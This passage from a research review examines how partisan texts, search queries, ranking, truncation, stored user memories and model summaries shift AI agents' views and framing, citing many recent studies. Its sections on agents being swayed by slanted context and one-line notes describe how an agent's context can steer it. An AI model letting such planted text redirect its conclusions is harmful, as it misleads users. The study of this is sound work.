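| Only the top 200 sentences | 90.0 | 13.3 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that the shifts come mainly from the broader framing of the whole text, not from specific information about the topic. The first half of their evidence supports this, at least for Grok, which changed just as many answers when the 200 most relevant sentences were missing.

The researchers write that the selected sentences alone fail to produce the same degree of change as the full text. But for Grok and conservative texts, 50 sentences produced exactly the same degree of change, and ten produced 85 percent of it. At 25 words per sentence, ten sentences are about 250 words, while the full texts have as many as 80,000.

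A simpler explanation is that a long partisan text reveals its outlook in many places, so a reader can pick it up from the most relevant sentences or from the rest. Removing some of the slanted passages, or keeping only a few, would then do little to reduce its influence. The selected sentences may also contain plenty of framing, since a sentence about welfare can be both relevant and full of loaded words. The experiment can't separate the effect of topical facts from that of framing unless someone rewrites those sentences in neutral language.

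The other results are less clear. DeepSeek changed only five of 30 answers after reading the full conservative texts, so its full-text and excerpt results differ by only one or two answers. With progressive texts, Grok's results for the blanked-out versions ranged from 53 to 83 percent and didn't fall steadily as the researchers removed more. Grok's 90 percent is also far above the 51 percent that any single text reached in the main experiment. Grok may be easily moved on these ten topics, and with results so close to the maximum, the measure would not show any extra effect of the full text.

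Grok's retained share for stated views was 0.40 after web research, but between 0.85 and 1 when it read sentences taken directly from conservative texts. The topics differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that shortening a text does little by itself to reduce its influence. They also suggest that web research had a weaker effect because the agents read other people's accounts of the texts, or because they put the material into their own words.

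### Ideological documents in retrieval-augmented generation

Many systems routinely give models excerpts. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection for passages that resemble the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Companies use RAG to give models current or specialized information and to reduce the number of facts the models make up.

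Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, tested the effect of ideological passages. They collected about 1,100 academic articles on COVID-19, about 120 of which promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine. Lexical multidimensional analysis identifies groups of word pairs, called dimensions, that tend to occur in the same articles, and a linguist then interprets each dimension as a discourse. The researchers chose 30 of the articles that best represented three of these dimensions as the document collection.

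GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small version of Qwen2.5 answered questions on these subjects. Each question came with the three passages most similar to it, all from one end of a single dimension. The researchers measured how closely the answers resembled reference texts from that end in vocabulary and, separately, in meaning. Answers based on the passages were closer to the reference texts than answers the models gave from their own knowledge. They were closer still when the prompt also described the ideology and told the model to reflect it.

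This is weaker evidence of ideological influence than it sounds. The ordinary RAG prompt told the models to use only the supplied passages and ignore what they already knew, so a model that followed instructions was almost certain to produce answers resembling those passages. The similarity scores also don't distinguish agreement from discussion. An answer that described the case for hydroxychloroquine and then rejected it would use much of the same vocabulary as one that accepted it. No model read the complete articles, so there is no baseline for calculating what share of the full text's influence the excerpts retained.

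In a follow-up, *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026), Salari, Amamou and colleagues tested whether temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each word, makes a difference. At low temperatures the model almost always picks the most likely word, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely words more often. They ran the same four models at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

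The answers generally resembled the ideological texts least at a temperature of 0.1. With the ordinary RAG prompt, the resemblance rose steadily up to 0.9. With the prompt that described the ideology, it peaked at 0.5 and then levelled off. The effect was statistically significant but small. Qwen2.5, the model whose answers were closest to the reference texts, scored above 0.85 for similarity of meaning at every temperature, with a peak of 0.864.

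The type of prompt had a much larger effect than temperature. On a standard measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, prompt type scored between 0.57 and 0.70, and temperature scored between 0.16 and 0.24. Lowering the temperature therefore does little to filter ideological influence.

Telling the model to stay neutral had somewhat more effect. Salari and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a description of the ideology and told the model not to adopt or reflect it. The similarity between its answers and the slanted text fell on every measure, most in vocabulary and least in meaning. A filter that removes loaded wording and keeps the substance would produce this pattern. But similarity in meaning partly reflects a shared subject, which answers to the same question must have.

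### Effects on later, unrelated tasks

Reading slanted text might also affect an agent's work on unrelated tasks, which Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) call persuasion propagation. They asked an agent for its position on a controversial claim, such as one about climate engineering research. The agent then read an argument for the opposite position, said whether it agreed, restated that position in its own words and named a consideration it would apply in future. Next, it did an unrelated task, either writing a program or researching a topic such as how to quit smoking. For comparison, other agents had either a neutral exchange of the same length or no earlier exchange. The main runs used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano.

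Compared with agents that had the neutral exchange, persuaded-at agents spent 56 percent longer on web research and visited 16 percent more domains. Adding the third group changes the picture:

| Web research (average per run) | No earlier exchange | Neutral exchange | Persuasive exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (seconds) | 83.1 | 61.5 | 95.9 |
| Searches | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Different pages visited | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
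| Different domains visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Agents that read a persuasive argument visited about as many domains as those that read nothing, while agents that had a neutral exchange visited fewer. The neutral group was also slowest in the coding task, taking 51 seconds on average, compared with 21 for agents with no exchange and 25 for those with a persuasive one. Agents behaved similarly whether or not the argument had changed their stated position, and more persuadable agents did not show larger effects. These results suggest that the earlier exchange affected the agents, but they are weak evidence that persuasion was the cause.

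The same study also shows how unstable a stated position can be. Jeong and colleagues counted how often an agent changed its position and kept the new one through eight unrelated questions. GPT-4.1 nano did so 52 percent of the time with no persuasive tactic, and between 63 and 69 percent of the time with the five tactics. Llama 3.1 8B did so 87 percent of the time with no tactic, and less often with each of the five. Without the no-tactic baseline, a reader would have attributed nearly all of these changes to persuasion.

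In another test, the researchers told each agent just before its task that it believed or disbelieved a claim, without trying to persuade it. This is closer to what happens when an agent opens a stored note. In 250 runs, agents told they believed the claim averaged 3.2 searches, compared with 4.4 for those told they disbelieved it and 4.3 for those given a neutral statement. The first group also visited about one page fewer. If this holds for larger models, a one-line note might affect how thoroughly an agent checks other things, as well as what it concludes about the claim itself.

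### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have tested the leading models of 2026 on the same comparison between reading and research. The closest newer work covers only parts of the problem.

Geng writes in the AIhub article that more capable models often shift their stated views more, perhaps because they take in more of what they read. The pattern isn't consistent, since GPT-5's views moved less than Claude Sonnet 4's or Grok 4's. But Bianchi (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, found something similar when he tried to shift models' answers to political questionnaires. Examples placed in the user's message clearly shifted the answers of larger and newer models, especially on economic questions, while small and older models responded little or erratically. System prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, had little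 effect. An agent usually receives what it reads as part of its working context, not as standing instructions, so Bianchi's results give no reason to expect newer agents to resist slanted text.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that a very short text can carry slant. It tested ten models on differently worded versions of the same political questions. Swapping one side's preferred terms for the other's moved the average answer by 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Building one side's assumptions into the question, instead of the other's, moved it by 1.14 points. Among open-weight models, changing the terms alone reversed which side the model supported in 17 percent of comparisons.

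In that study, the slanted words were in the user's question, which a model may be more likely to go along with than a web page. But the changes involved only a few words, so similar wording could fit in even a short search excerpt.

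## Search, ranking and truncation

Search removes far more text than summarizing does. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for research agents, has a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents that average 5,179 words. A search returns five of them, each cut to its first 512 tokens. One search therefore shows the agent about 2,000 of more than 500 million words, before any model has summarized anything. Which words the agent sees depends on how it phrases the query, how the search system ranks the documents, which pages the agent opens, where the software cuts them off and when the agent stops searching.

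### The query

An agent could search for "rent control effect on housing supply" or for "how rent control destroys housing". Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, measured how much such wording affects retrieval. They used about 17,000 news articles, split equally between left- and right-leaning articles on each story, and had a model write 3,723 pairs of queries. Each pair covered the same aspect of the same story, with one query leaning left and the other right. In one pair, the left-leaning query asked how a $10.10 minimum wage would benefit low-income workers, and the right-leaning one asked how it would lead to job losses.

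All six retrieval systems returned a more right-leaning set of articles for the right-leaning queries. The gap was about twice as large for keyword search and OpenAI's embedding model as for the four open models. The same tendency appeared with real questions from Reddit. Some of this is correct behavior, since a question about job losses should return articles about job losses. But an agent that adopts a user's slanted wording will still read a one-sided selection from a balanced collection.

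The effect of a political query is less predictable on live search engines. Poudel and Weninger (2025), in *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*, searched for 57 debate topics on Google News, Bing News and DuckDuckGo News in September 2024, with and without the word "Biden" or "Trump". Queries with a name returned headlines that differed more from one another and more often framed the topic as a conflict or a strategic contest. The framing result is shaky because human coders often disagreed about which frame a headline used. Adding "Trump" shifted the results towards left-leaning outlets on all three engines.

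Poudel and Weninger suggest that the engines may be offsetting the query's slant, or that left-leaning outlets may publish more about Trump. The second explanation is simpler, because a politician's name changes the subject of a query as well as its slant. It would also explain the difference from Tang's results, where the queries contained one side's arguments.

Agents can also build a user's guess into their queries. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models questions about fictional people and events, so that the models had to rely on search. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. This lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 percentage points. The share of its runs that retrieved any document contradicting the guess fell by 55.5 points, partly because it searched for the suggested name. Claude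 Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

A stored note such as "Eastmere's rent cap cost the city 4,000 new homes" could have the same effect as a user's guess. Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis helped several models, but not all. With that instruction, MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary documents more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

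### Ranking and position bias

Many search systems rank documents with an embedding model, which represents each document as a single vector. In most of these models, the opening of a document has too much influence on the vector. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) tested this by moving the same sentence of evidence to different places in a document. Retrieval scores fell when the sentence was no longer at the start.

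In *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 85 out of 100 on questions whose answer began in the first 100 characters of a passage, and 71 when the answer began after the first 500. Keyword search showed no such decline, and neither did rerankers, which are models that read the query and a document together. But rerankers are slow, so search systems usually apply them only to a shortlist.

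Embedding models tend to be more sensitive to a relevant passage's position in longer documents. *PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with the relevant passage in 20 parts of the document. It measured sensitivity as one minus the worst position's score divided by the best position's score. This averaged 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens and 0.41 for documents of about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens.

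Suppose the Eastmere newspaper also ran a 1,400-word version of its article, or about 1,900 tokens. It opens the same way, and only the last paragraph mentions that Build Eastmere's estimate ignores a rise in interest rates over the same two years. An agent searching for "Eastmere rent cap new homes" would find the article easily. A search for "Eastmere interest rates housebuilding" could expose the weakness in the estimate, but it would be more likely to miss the article. If *PosIR*'s average result applied here, retrieval could be up to 41 percent worse for the caveat than for the best-placed passage.

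That figure is a worst case. For the longest documents, sensitivity ranged from 0.18 to 0.81 across models, and the most sensitive, NV-Embed-v2, favoured the end of the document. The bias also comes partly from training. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight models on questions whose answers came from the beginning, middle or end of documents, and each model came to favour the position it had trained on. Training on an even mix of positions reduced the sensitivity by 56 to 87 percent.

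The order of search results can also change an agent's answer. Xiao and Yu showed agents the same three results, placing first either the document that supported the right answer or the one that supported the wrong answer. Putting the wrong one first increased wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points in nine of the ten models. Too many of the tenth model's responses were missing to judge the effect. When the prompt contained all the relevant documents in full, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models.

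The two versions also differed in how many documents agents could read, so full texts may not be what protected agents from the effects of ranking. The full set had three documents supporting the right answer and two supporting the wrong one. Agents that had to search could make only three tool calls, enough for one search and two pages. They could easily end up with one document on each side, and the order may then have acted as a tie-breaker.

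Models also gave wrong answers for different reasons. When the wrong document was listed first, Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 runs where it opened the right document, but it did in 43 percent of the runs where it didn't open that document. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66 percent of the runs where it opened the right document. Agents may still be less sensitive to order than people. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most language models choosing from randomly ordered lists showed less position bias than human participants.

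### Excerpts and the choice of pages

A few words can determine whether an excerpt includes a claim's source. Xiao and Yu's search tool showed nine words of each document, and another experiment, described below, showed 40. Applied to the original Eastmere article, with the 23-word excerpt from earlier for comparison, these limits give:

| Words shown | Last words of the excerpt | What the agent learns |
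|---|---|---|
| 9 | "since the council capped" | The cranes have vanished |
| 23 | "4,000 new homes" | The estimate, without its source |
| 40 | "new housing fell by" | The estimate and its source, but not the size of the fall in permits |

The 23-word cut leaves out the source, which takes up only the next 11 words. As in the earlier worked example, a loaded claim without its source can sway a reader more than the full article does. The nine-word excerpt avoids this problem only because it stops before the estimate.

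The agent then chooses which results to open and use, and a stored memory about the user can affect that choice. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six OpenAI and Anthropic models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the search tool returned the same ten articles in shuffled order: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one containing a false claim or conspiracy theory. In most runs, the agent had a short memory about the user, with no instructions on how to use it. Hagar recorded which articles the agents cited in 3,000 trials and compared runs with a memory to runs without one.

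| Memory about the user | Change in citations |
|---|---|
| Likes to read a named publisher | That publisher was among the first three citations in 33 to 39 more answers per 100 |
| Identifies as a Republican | First three citations moved right by 0.125 |
| Identifies as a Democrat | First three citations moved left by 0.035 (not significant) |
| Works as a professor or real estate broker | No significant change |
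| Distrusts mainstream media | First three citations moved right by 0.123, and the misinformation article appeared in 6 more answers per 100 |
| Keeps a houseplant on their desk | No detectable change |

The scale for political balance runs from −1, where all the cited publishers lean left, to 1, where all lean right. The Republican memory had the same effect as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about every fifth answer. The occupations tested whether agents would infer politics from a job, since professors in the United States lean Democratic and estate brokers lean Republican. The agents apparently either did not make this inference or did not act on it.

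The result for media distrust is harder to interpret, because that memory also said the user was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. The rise in misinformation citations came mainly from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited such articles in 54 percent of answers with the memory and 24 percent without it. The OpenAI models never cited them. An agent may also cite an article to reject it.

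Hagar's experiment used fixed search results, so it shows that a one-line note can change which of the available sources an agent uses. In ordinary use, the note could also change the agent's queries, and therefore which sources it finds.

Some agents never see the full page. *Needle in the Web* (2025) reports that Search-R1, an open-source agent that receives only chunks of pages, sometimes had the right page in its search results but failed to return it as the answer.

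### Cutting pages short

Even after an agent opens a page, a length limit may remove part of it, and these limits vary widely. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) gives its agents up to 12,000 tokens per page, about six times the length of the long Eastmere article. With a limit of 512 tokens, an agent would get roughly the first quarter of the article and lose the paragraph about interest rates. One common agent design, which *FocusAgent* (2025) uses as a baseline, removes text from the bottom of pages that are too long.

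Keeping only the opening of each document works fairly well for finding facts. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, the first 512 tokens of at least one relevant document contained the answer for 86.5 percent of the questions. But those questions have short factual answers, and each answer appears in about three documents. A caveat about a campaign group's estimate may appear in only one article, and truncation may remove it because news writers usually put the main claim first and the details later.

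Truncation cuts the end of an article regardless of what it says, so it protects an agent from slant only by accident. It would remove a closing attack on the council from an article that opens with permit figures, but it would also remove the weaknesses of the landlords' estimate from an article that opens with the estimate and leaves its weaknesses to the end. Removing a partisan ending can also do harm, because it can hide the fact that the article is advocacy. In the Eastmere article, the clearest sign of advocacy is the loaded closing demand that the council "end the chokehold now".

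Nor can developers count on a shorter text being less persuasive, as Grok 4's response to Geng's ten-sentence excerpts showed.

An agent can request missing text only if it can detect that text is missing. *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents, found truncation markers in only 0.92 percent of 56,164 tool outputs, but at least one appeared in 367 of 600 runs. The paper recommends that software notify the agent when it removes text and provide a way to retrieve it.

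### How early evidence affects later searches

An agent usually searches several times, and what it has already read affects what it looks for next. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could distort the agent's conclusions. An agent that first reads a document supporting a claim may write similar queries, open more supporting documents and stop before it finds any evidence against the claim. Its report can then cite every source correctly and still misrepresent the available evidence.

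One experiment used Open Deep Research, a public agent, running on the model Qwen2.5-32B. For each of 36 debatable claims, the agent searched a fixed pool of documents labelled as supporting or opposing the claim. The search tool favoured supporting documents in one run and opposing documents in a paired run. Three repetitions per claim produced 108 pairs. Both runs in a pair began with the same query, but by the fourth search 64 percent of the pairs had different queries and 75 percent had selected different sequences of documents.

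The researchers scored each document from −1 (against the claim) to 1 (for it). After two searches, the average score of the documents read differed by 0.58 between the two rankings, although both rankings drew on the same pool.

They then tried to estimate the average score of the whole pool from the few documents the agent had read. Their method, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), starts from this formula:

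m̄ + (1/K) Σ (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N pₜ sₜ)

Before the search, a separate model predicts a score for each of the N documents, and m̄ is the average prediction. The search runs for at most K rounds. For the document read in round t, Yₜ is the actual score, mₜ is the predicted score and pₜ is the probability that the agent would choose it. The probability that the search would last until round t is sₜ. The more likely the agent was to read a document, the less that document counts.

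If a pool holds two articles about Eastmere, one scored 1 and the other −1, the true average is 0. Suppose the agent reads only one, and the ranking gives it an 80 percent chance of choosing the first. Over many runs, the average score of what it reads is 0.6. If the predicted score is 0 for both, the formula gives 1/(2 × 0.8), or 0.625, when the agent reads the first article and −1/(2 × 0.2), or −2.5, when it reads the second. Over many runs, these values average 0.

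A single run can still give −2.5 on a scale that ends at −1. For the public agent, CESS limits the result to the scale's range and then moves it halfway back to the prediction. The two results become 0.31 and −0.5, with an average of 0.15. Some of the bias returns, but the estimates vary much less.

The results for the public agent after two searches were:

| Estimate of the pool's average | Mean error | Difference between rankings | Wrong direction |
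|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the documents read | 0.573 | 0.585 | 49% |
| Prediction made before the search | 0.240 | 0 | 33% |
| CESS | 0.229 | 0.075 | 31% |

"Wrong direction" means that the estimate misclassified the evidence as for, against or balanced. Compared with averaging the documents the agent read, CESS reduced the error by 60 percent and the effect of ranking by 87 percent. But most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction, which used nothing the agent found. Two documents are also a tiny sample, so their average would often be wrong even if the agent picked them at random. On 200 medical questions with four searches each, CESS reduced the error by 9 percent and the effect of ranking by 39 percent.

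These figures describe the documents the agent read, and the agent may weigh them differently in its written conclusion. CESS also needs the full list of documents and the probability of choosing each one, which nobody has for the open web. If the agent had no chance of reading some documents, the method gives a range instead of a single estimate. When those documents make up a fifth of the pool, the range is 0.4 wide. The university study on Eastmere's neighbours would be one of them if none of the agent's queries could return it.

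### When the agent stops

The public agent always made four searches, so that test could not measure early stopping. Xiao and colleagues examined stopping in a separate experiment with 4,800 runs on medical questions. The documents were chosen either by the agent or at random, and the search lasted either until the agent stopped or for a fixed ten rounds. Agents that could stop did so after about five rounds.

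The researchers ran each question three times to measure how consistently the effects differed between questions, on a scale from 0 (the differences are noise) to 1 (they recur exactly). The effect of letting the agent select documents scored about 0.68, and that of letting it stop scored about 0.10. The low score doesn't rule out a stopping effect common to all questions, but it gives little support to the idea that agents reliably stop early on particular questions because the first documents agree.

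Other research suggests that agents often stop searching for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), small models kept querying sources they had judged useless. One model stopped earlier when given permission to stop, regardless of what it had found. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a test in which trained search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5 percent of runs.

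An agent that continues may also stay on the wrong track. In Xiao and Yu's experiments, Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 87 percent of runs after ten neutral steps, but only 23.5 percent after ten steps towards a dead end.

The fewer documents an agent reads, the more its conclusion depends on the ones the search system ranked first, even though an arbitrary cutoff does not itself favour either political side.

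## What model-written summaries do to political framing

Truncation removes part of an article, but a summary also rewords whatever it keeps. It can preserve the article's slant, weaken it, reverse it or add slant of its own. Researchers seem to disagree about which of these usually happens. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that models' summaries converge towards the political centre. Pastorino and Moosavi found that many models frame the news more often than human summarizers do, and *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) found that summaries leaned towards the Democrats. Most of the apparent conflict arises because the teams measured different things.

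### How researchers measure framing

Researchers check cheaper labeling methods against expert labels. For *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in fields such as journalism and foreign policy to judge AI answers to political questions. The specialists followed detailed written rules, which differed for factual, loaded and open-ended questions, but they still disagreed fairly often about slant. Their agreement on whether an answer was neutral was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Their agreement on whether an answer leaned left, right or neither way was 0.65.

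Experts are slow and expensive, so most studies use language models as judges, either one model or several that vote. Models can be good judges. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared five models' partisanship scores for 250 television segments with the average scores from human coders. The model scores accounted for 75 to 84 percent of the variation in the human scores.

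But models do much worse at sorting news articles into left, centre and right. Kennedy and colleagues tested nine models on 12,000 articles, using labels from AllSides, an organization that rates media bias. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched 48 percent of the labels, while guessing would match 33 percent. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) also reports that models overestimated how well their own debiasing of news would work on readers.

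Ideology classifiers are smaller models trained on texts with known political labels. They are fast and consistent, but they have to label everything, including sentences like "Permits for new housing fell by 30 percent". Sentiment classifiers sort text into positive, negative and neutral, categories that are only loosely related to politics. Attacks on Eastmere's council and on its landlords would both count as negative.

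Detecting what a summarizer left out requires comparing the summary with the article, so a method that uses only the summary can't detect omissions.

### How much of a source's slant survives

The most direct way to see how a summary changes an article is to apply the same test to both. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane et al., 2025) did this for sentiment and found that, averaged across the models tested, 26.42 percent of summaries had a different sentiment from the source.

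An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives the direction of the changes. It covers four small or older models and has a lower overall rate, 21.86 percent. GPT-4o-mini classified 1,000 broadcast interviews from NPR and CNN, and then each model's summaries of them. Averaging the four models gives:

| Change in sentiment | Share of interview summaries |
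|---|---|
| No change | 76.3% |
| Positive or negative to neutral | 13.0% |
| Neutral to positive or negative | 10.4% |
| Positive to negative, or the reverse | 0.3% |

The summaries weakened the political framing slightly more often than they strengthened it, and they very rarely reversed it. Most changes were between negative and neutral, in both directions. Some are probably classification errors, because a text near the border between the two could get either label. The net movement towards neutral is therefore small and uncertain.

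Sentiment is also a poor guide to how a summary affects its readers. In the earlier version, when summaries of Amazon product reviews changed the sentiment, they most often changed it from positive to neutral, which should make a product less attractive. Yet in the published version, people were 32 percent more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The two versions tested different sets of models, which may explain part of the mismatch, but the published result still shows that a summary can be more persuasive than its source.

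Alessa and colleagues also measured whether summaries overuse the opening of a text. They split each source into thirds and used embeddings to compare each third with the summary. They counted a summary as biased if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05, which happened in 10.12 percent of cases. The measure leaves out the final third, so it would not detect a summary that covered the first two-thirds evenly and dropped the ending. In the long version of the Eastmere article, the caveat about interest rates comes at the end.

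Kennedy and colleagues had nine models summarize 1,000 articles, divided evenly between left, centre and right. For each article, each model wrote a faithful summary, a centrist one, a left-leaning one and a right-leaning one, each about 100 tokens long. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the political leaning of every summary. For seven of the models, the table shows how often Gemini's label matched the article's AllSides label (for faithful summaries) or the requested leaning (for the others).

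| Model | Faithful | Centrist | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6% | 97.4% | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 93.6% | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Grok 4 | 44.2% | 92.4% | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5% | 95.2% | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9% | 95.2% | 51.9% | 32.4% |
| Phi 4 mini | 39.5% | 90.8% | 17.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.8% | 89.4% | 11.8% | 6.8% |

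When a summary meant to lean left or right missed its target, Gemini usually labelled it centrist and rarely assigned it to the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that this collapse towards the centre happens because safety training makes models cautious, but they did not test this. The lower scores for right-leaning summaries could mean either that the models wrote weaker ones or that Gemini was less likely to recognize them as right-leaning.

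An agent rarely asks for a slanted summary, so the faithful column is the relevant one. The scores in that column are low, but Gemini also struggled with the 12,000 complete articles, where its agreement with the AllSides labels was 0.205 on Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance. With evenly balanced labels, that is about 47 percent correct, or 14 percentage points better than guessing. On faithful summaries by the first five models in the table, Gemini was 8 to 11 points better than guessing.

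By this rough estimate, Gemini could detect 55 to 80 percent as much political signal in a 100-token summary as in a full article. The estimate compares two different samples of articles, and with 1,000 articles each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. It suggests that ordinary summarizing removes less slant than the phrase "collapse towards the centre" implies, though it doesn't measure the retained share, which concerns the reader's conclusions. Gemini also overused the centre label on full articles, so some of the apparent centrism comes from its labelling rather than from the summaries.

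Some earlier research treated the loss of an author's slant as a defect. P3SUM, a 2023 system that Kennedy and colleagues cite, was designed to preserve the author's political perspective in news summaries.

### Comparison with human summaries

Pastorino and Moosavi asked whether models frame the news more often than people do. They used XSum, a collection of BBC articles each paired with a one-sentence human summary, and gathered 15,499 summaries from 27 systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Claude. A summary counted as framed if it presented events through an identifiable interpretation, for example by assigning blame, using evaluative words or emphasizing some facts over others.

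Three OpenAI models voted on each summary. A linguist also labelled 320 of the model-written summaries, consulting a second expert when unsure. Agreement between the jury and these expert labels was 0.616 on Cohen's kappa, which is reasonable but far from perfect. The experts judged 77.8 percent of the summaries that the jury called framed to be framed, along with 16.3 percent of those that the jury called unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the jury's results. If the jury calls a proportion p of a system's summaries framed, the corrected rate is

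0.778p + 0.163(1 − p)

Scores on this measure can range only from 16.3 to 77.8 percent, and a 10-point gap in the jury's votes shrinks to about 6 points.

Among human-written summaries, those of political news had the highest framing rate, about 53 percent, and nearly all the more capable models exceeded it. Many of the larger models also exceeded the human rate of 31 percent for health and science news. Smaller models often fell below the human rates, but Pastorino and Moosavi attribute this partly to summaries too poor to express a frame.

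Within a model family, larger versions tended to frame slightly less, but size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Training on XSum's human summaries had a clearer effect, lowering the framing rate by 8 to 19 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval). So framing rates depend partly on the kind of summary a model has learned to write, and high rates are not an inevitable result of compressing an article into a few words.

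The comparison with human summaries is imperfect because the correction comes entirely from model-written summaries, and the jury may make different mistakes on human ones. Length may also matter, since a longer summary has more room for a judgment than a one-sentence reference does. Framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, although the correlation between length and framing was weak (0.19).

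More importantly, the comparison is with the human summary, not the article. If a BBC article called something a scandal and the model repeated the word, the jury could count the summary as framed, just as if the model had introduced the word. The results show that capable models often include more interpretation than a human summarizer would, but not how much of it they added themselves rather than took from the article. The labels also don't record which political side a frame favours, if any.

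### Which side the summaries favour

Vijay and colleagues measured whether model-written summaries lean Democratic or Republican. They collected 20,344 news articles on abortion, gun control, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models from 2023 summarized each article three times: once with no political instruction, once from a pro-Democratic perspective and once from a pro-Republican one. They then trained classifiers to distinguish the default summaries from each partisan set. The less accurately a classifier separates two sets, the more similar they are.

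The polarization index is the classifier's accuracy on Democratic versus default summaries, minus its accuracy on Republican versus default summaries. If the two accuracies are 60 and 63 percent, the index is −3, which means the default summaries are slightly closer to the Democratic ones. The index averaged −2.83 points and reached −9.49 for PaLM 2 on gun control. Vicuna-7B's index averaged −0.04 and was slightly positive on two topics.

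This lean is small, and it may not have come from the summarizer. The index doesn't account for the slant of the articles. If the articles leaned towards the Democrats, faithful summaries would too. The index would also be negative if the models wrote more exaggerated Republican summaries than Democratic ones. A score near zero could mean that a model didn't follow the political instructions, so all three of its summaries were alike.

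Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, got a very different result with summaries of several articles at once. They tested 13 open models on 181 news events, each covered by left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. In one test, they gave the models equal numbers of articles from each group. An ideology classifier labelled only 4 to 22 percent of the summaries' content as centrist, 25 to 54 percent as left-leaning and 38 to 66 percent as right-leaning.

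Kennedy and colleagues found too much centrism, while Huang and colleagues found too little. The studies also differ on the direction of the lean. LLaMA-7B had the strongest average lean towards the Democrats in the study by Vijay and colleagues, but in the study by Huang and colleagues, nearly half or most of the content from each of the four Llama 3 models was right-leaning. The models are from different generations, but the different measuring methods are at least as likely to explain this. Huang and colleagues compared the classifier's results for the summaries with the publishers' ratings, not with its results for the articles. If the classifier rarely labels anything as centrist, balanced summaries would look polarized.

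The same study found that the largest model in a family was often not the fairest. The table compares the medium-sized models the researchers preferred with the largest ones.

| Model | Gap between most and least represented side (lower is better) | Distance from the input's political mix (lower is better) | Sentences with neutral sentiment | Named entities kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.481 | 0.540 | 48.9% | 10.3% |
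| Gemma 3 27B | 0.578 | 0.517 | 45.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.590 | 0.413 | 44.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.613 | 0.420 | 41.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.553 | 0.470 | 41.1% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.496 | 0.589 | 53.3% | 8.0% |

The medium-sized Llama model is better on all four measures and the medium-sized Gemma model on three. The largest Qwen model treats the sides more equally and writes more neutral sentences, but its summaries are further from the political mix of the input. Treating the sides equally and matching the input are both forms of fairness, but they can conflict. If three of five articles come from left-leaning outlets, a summary can't both give each side equal space and reflect the proportions in the input.

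Huang and colleagues don't establish why larger models fail to do better. One possible reason is that ordinary training for better summaries doesn't reward a fair balance between sources. In all three model families, the largest models also kept fewer of the people, places and organizations named in the articles, and a more selective summary leaves more room for uneven selection.

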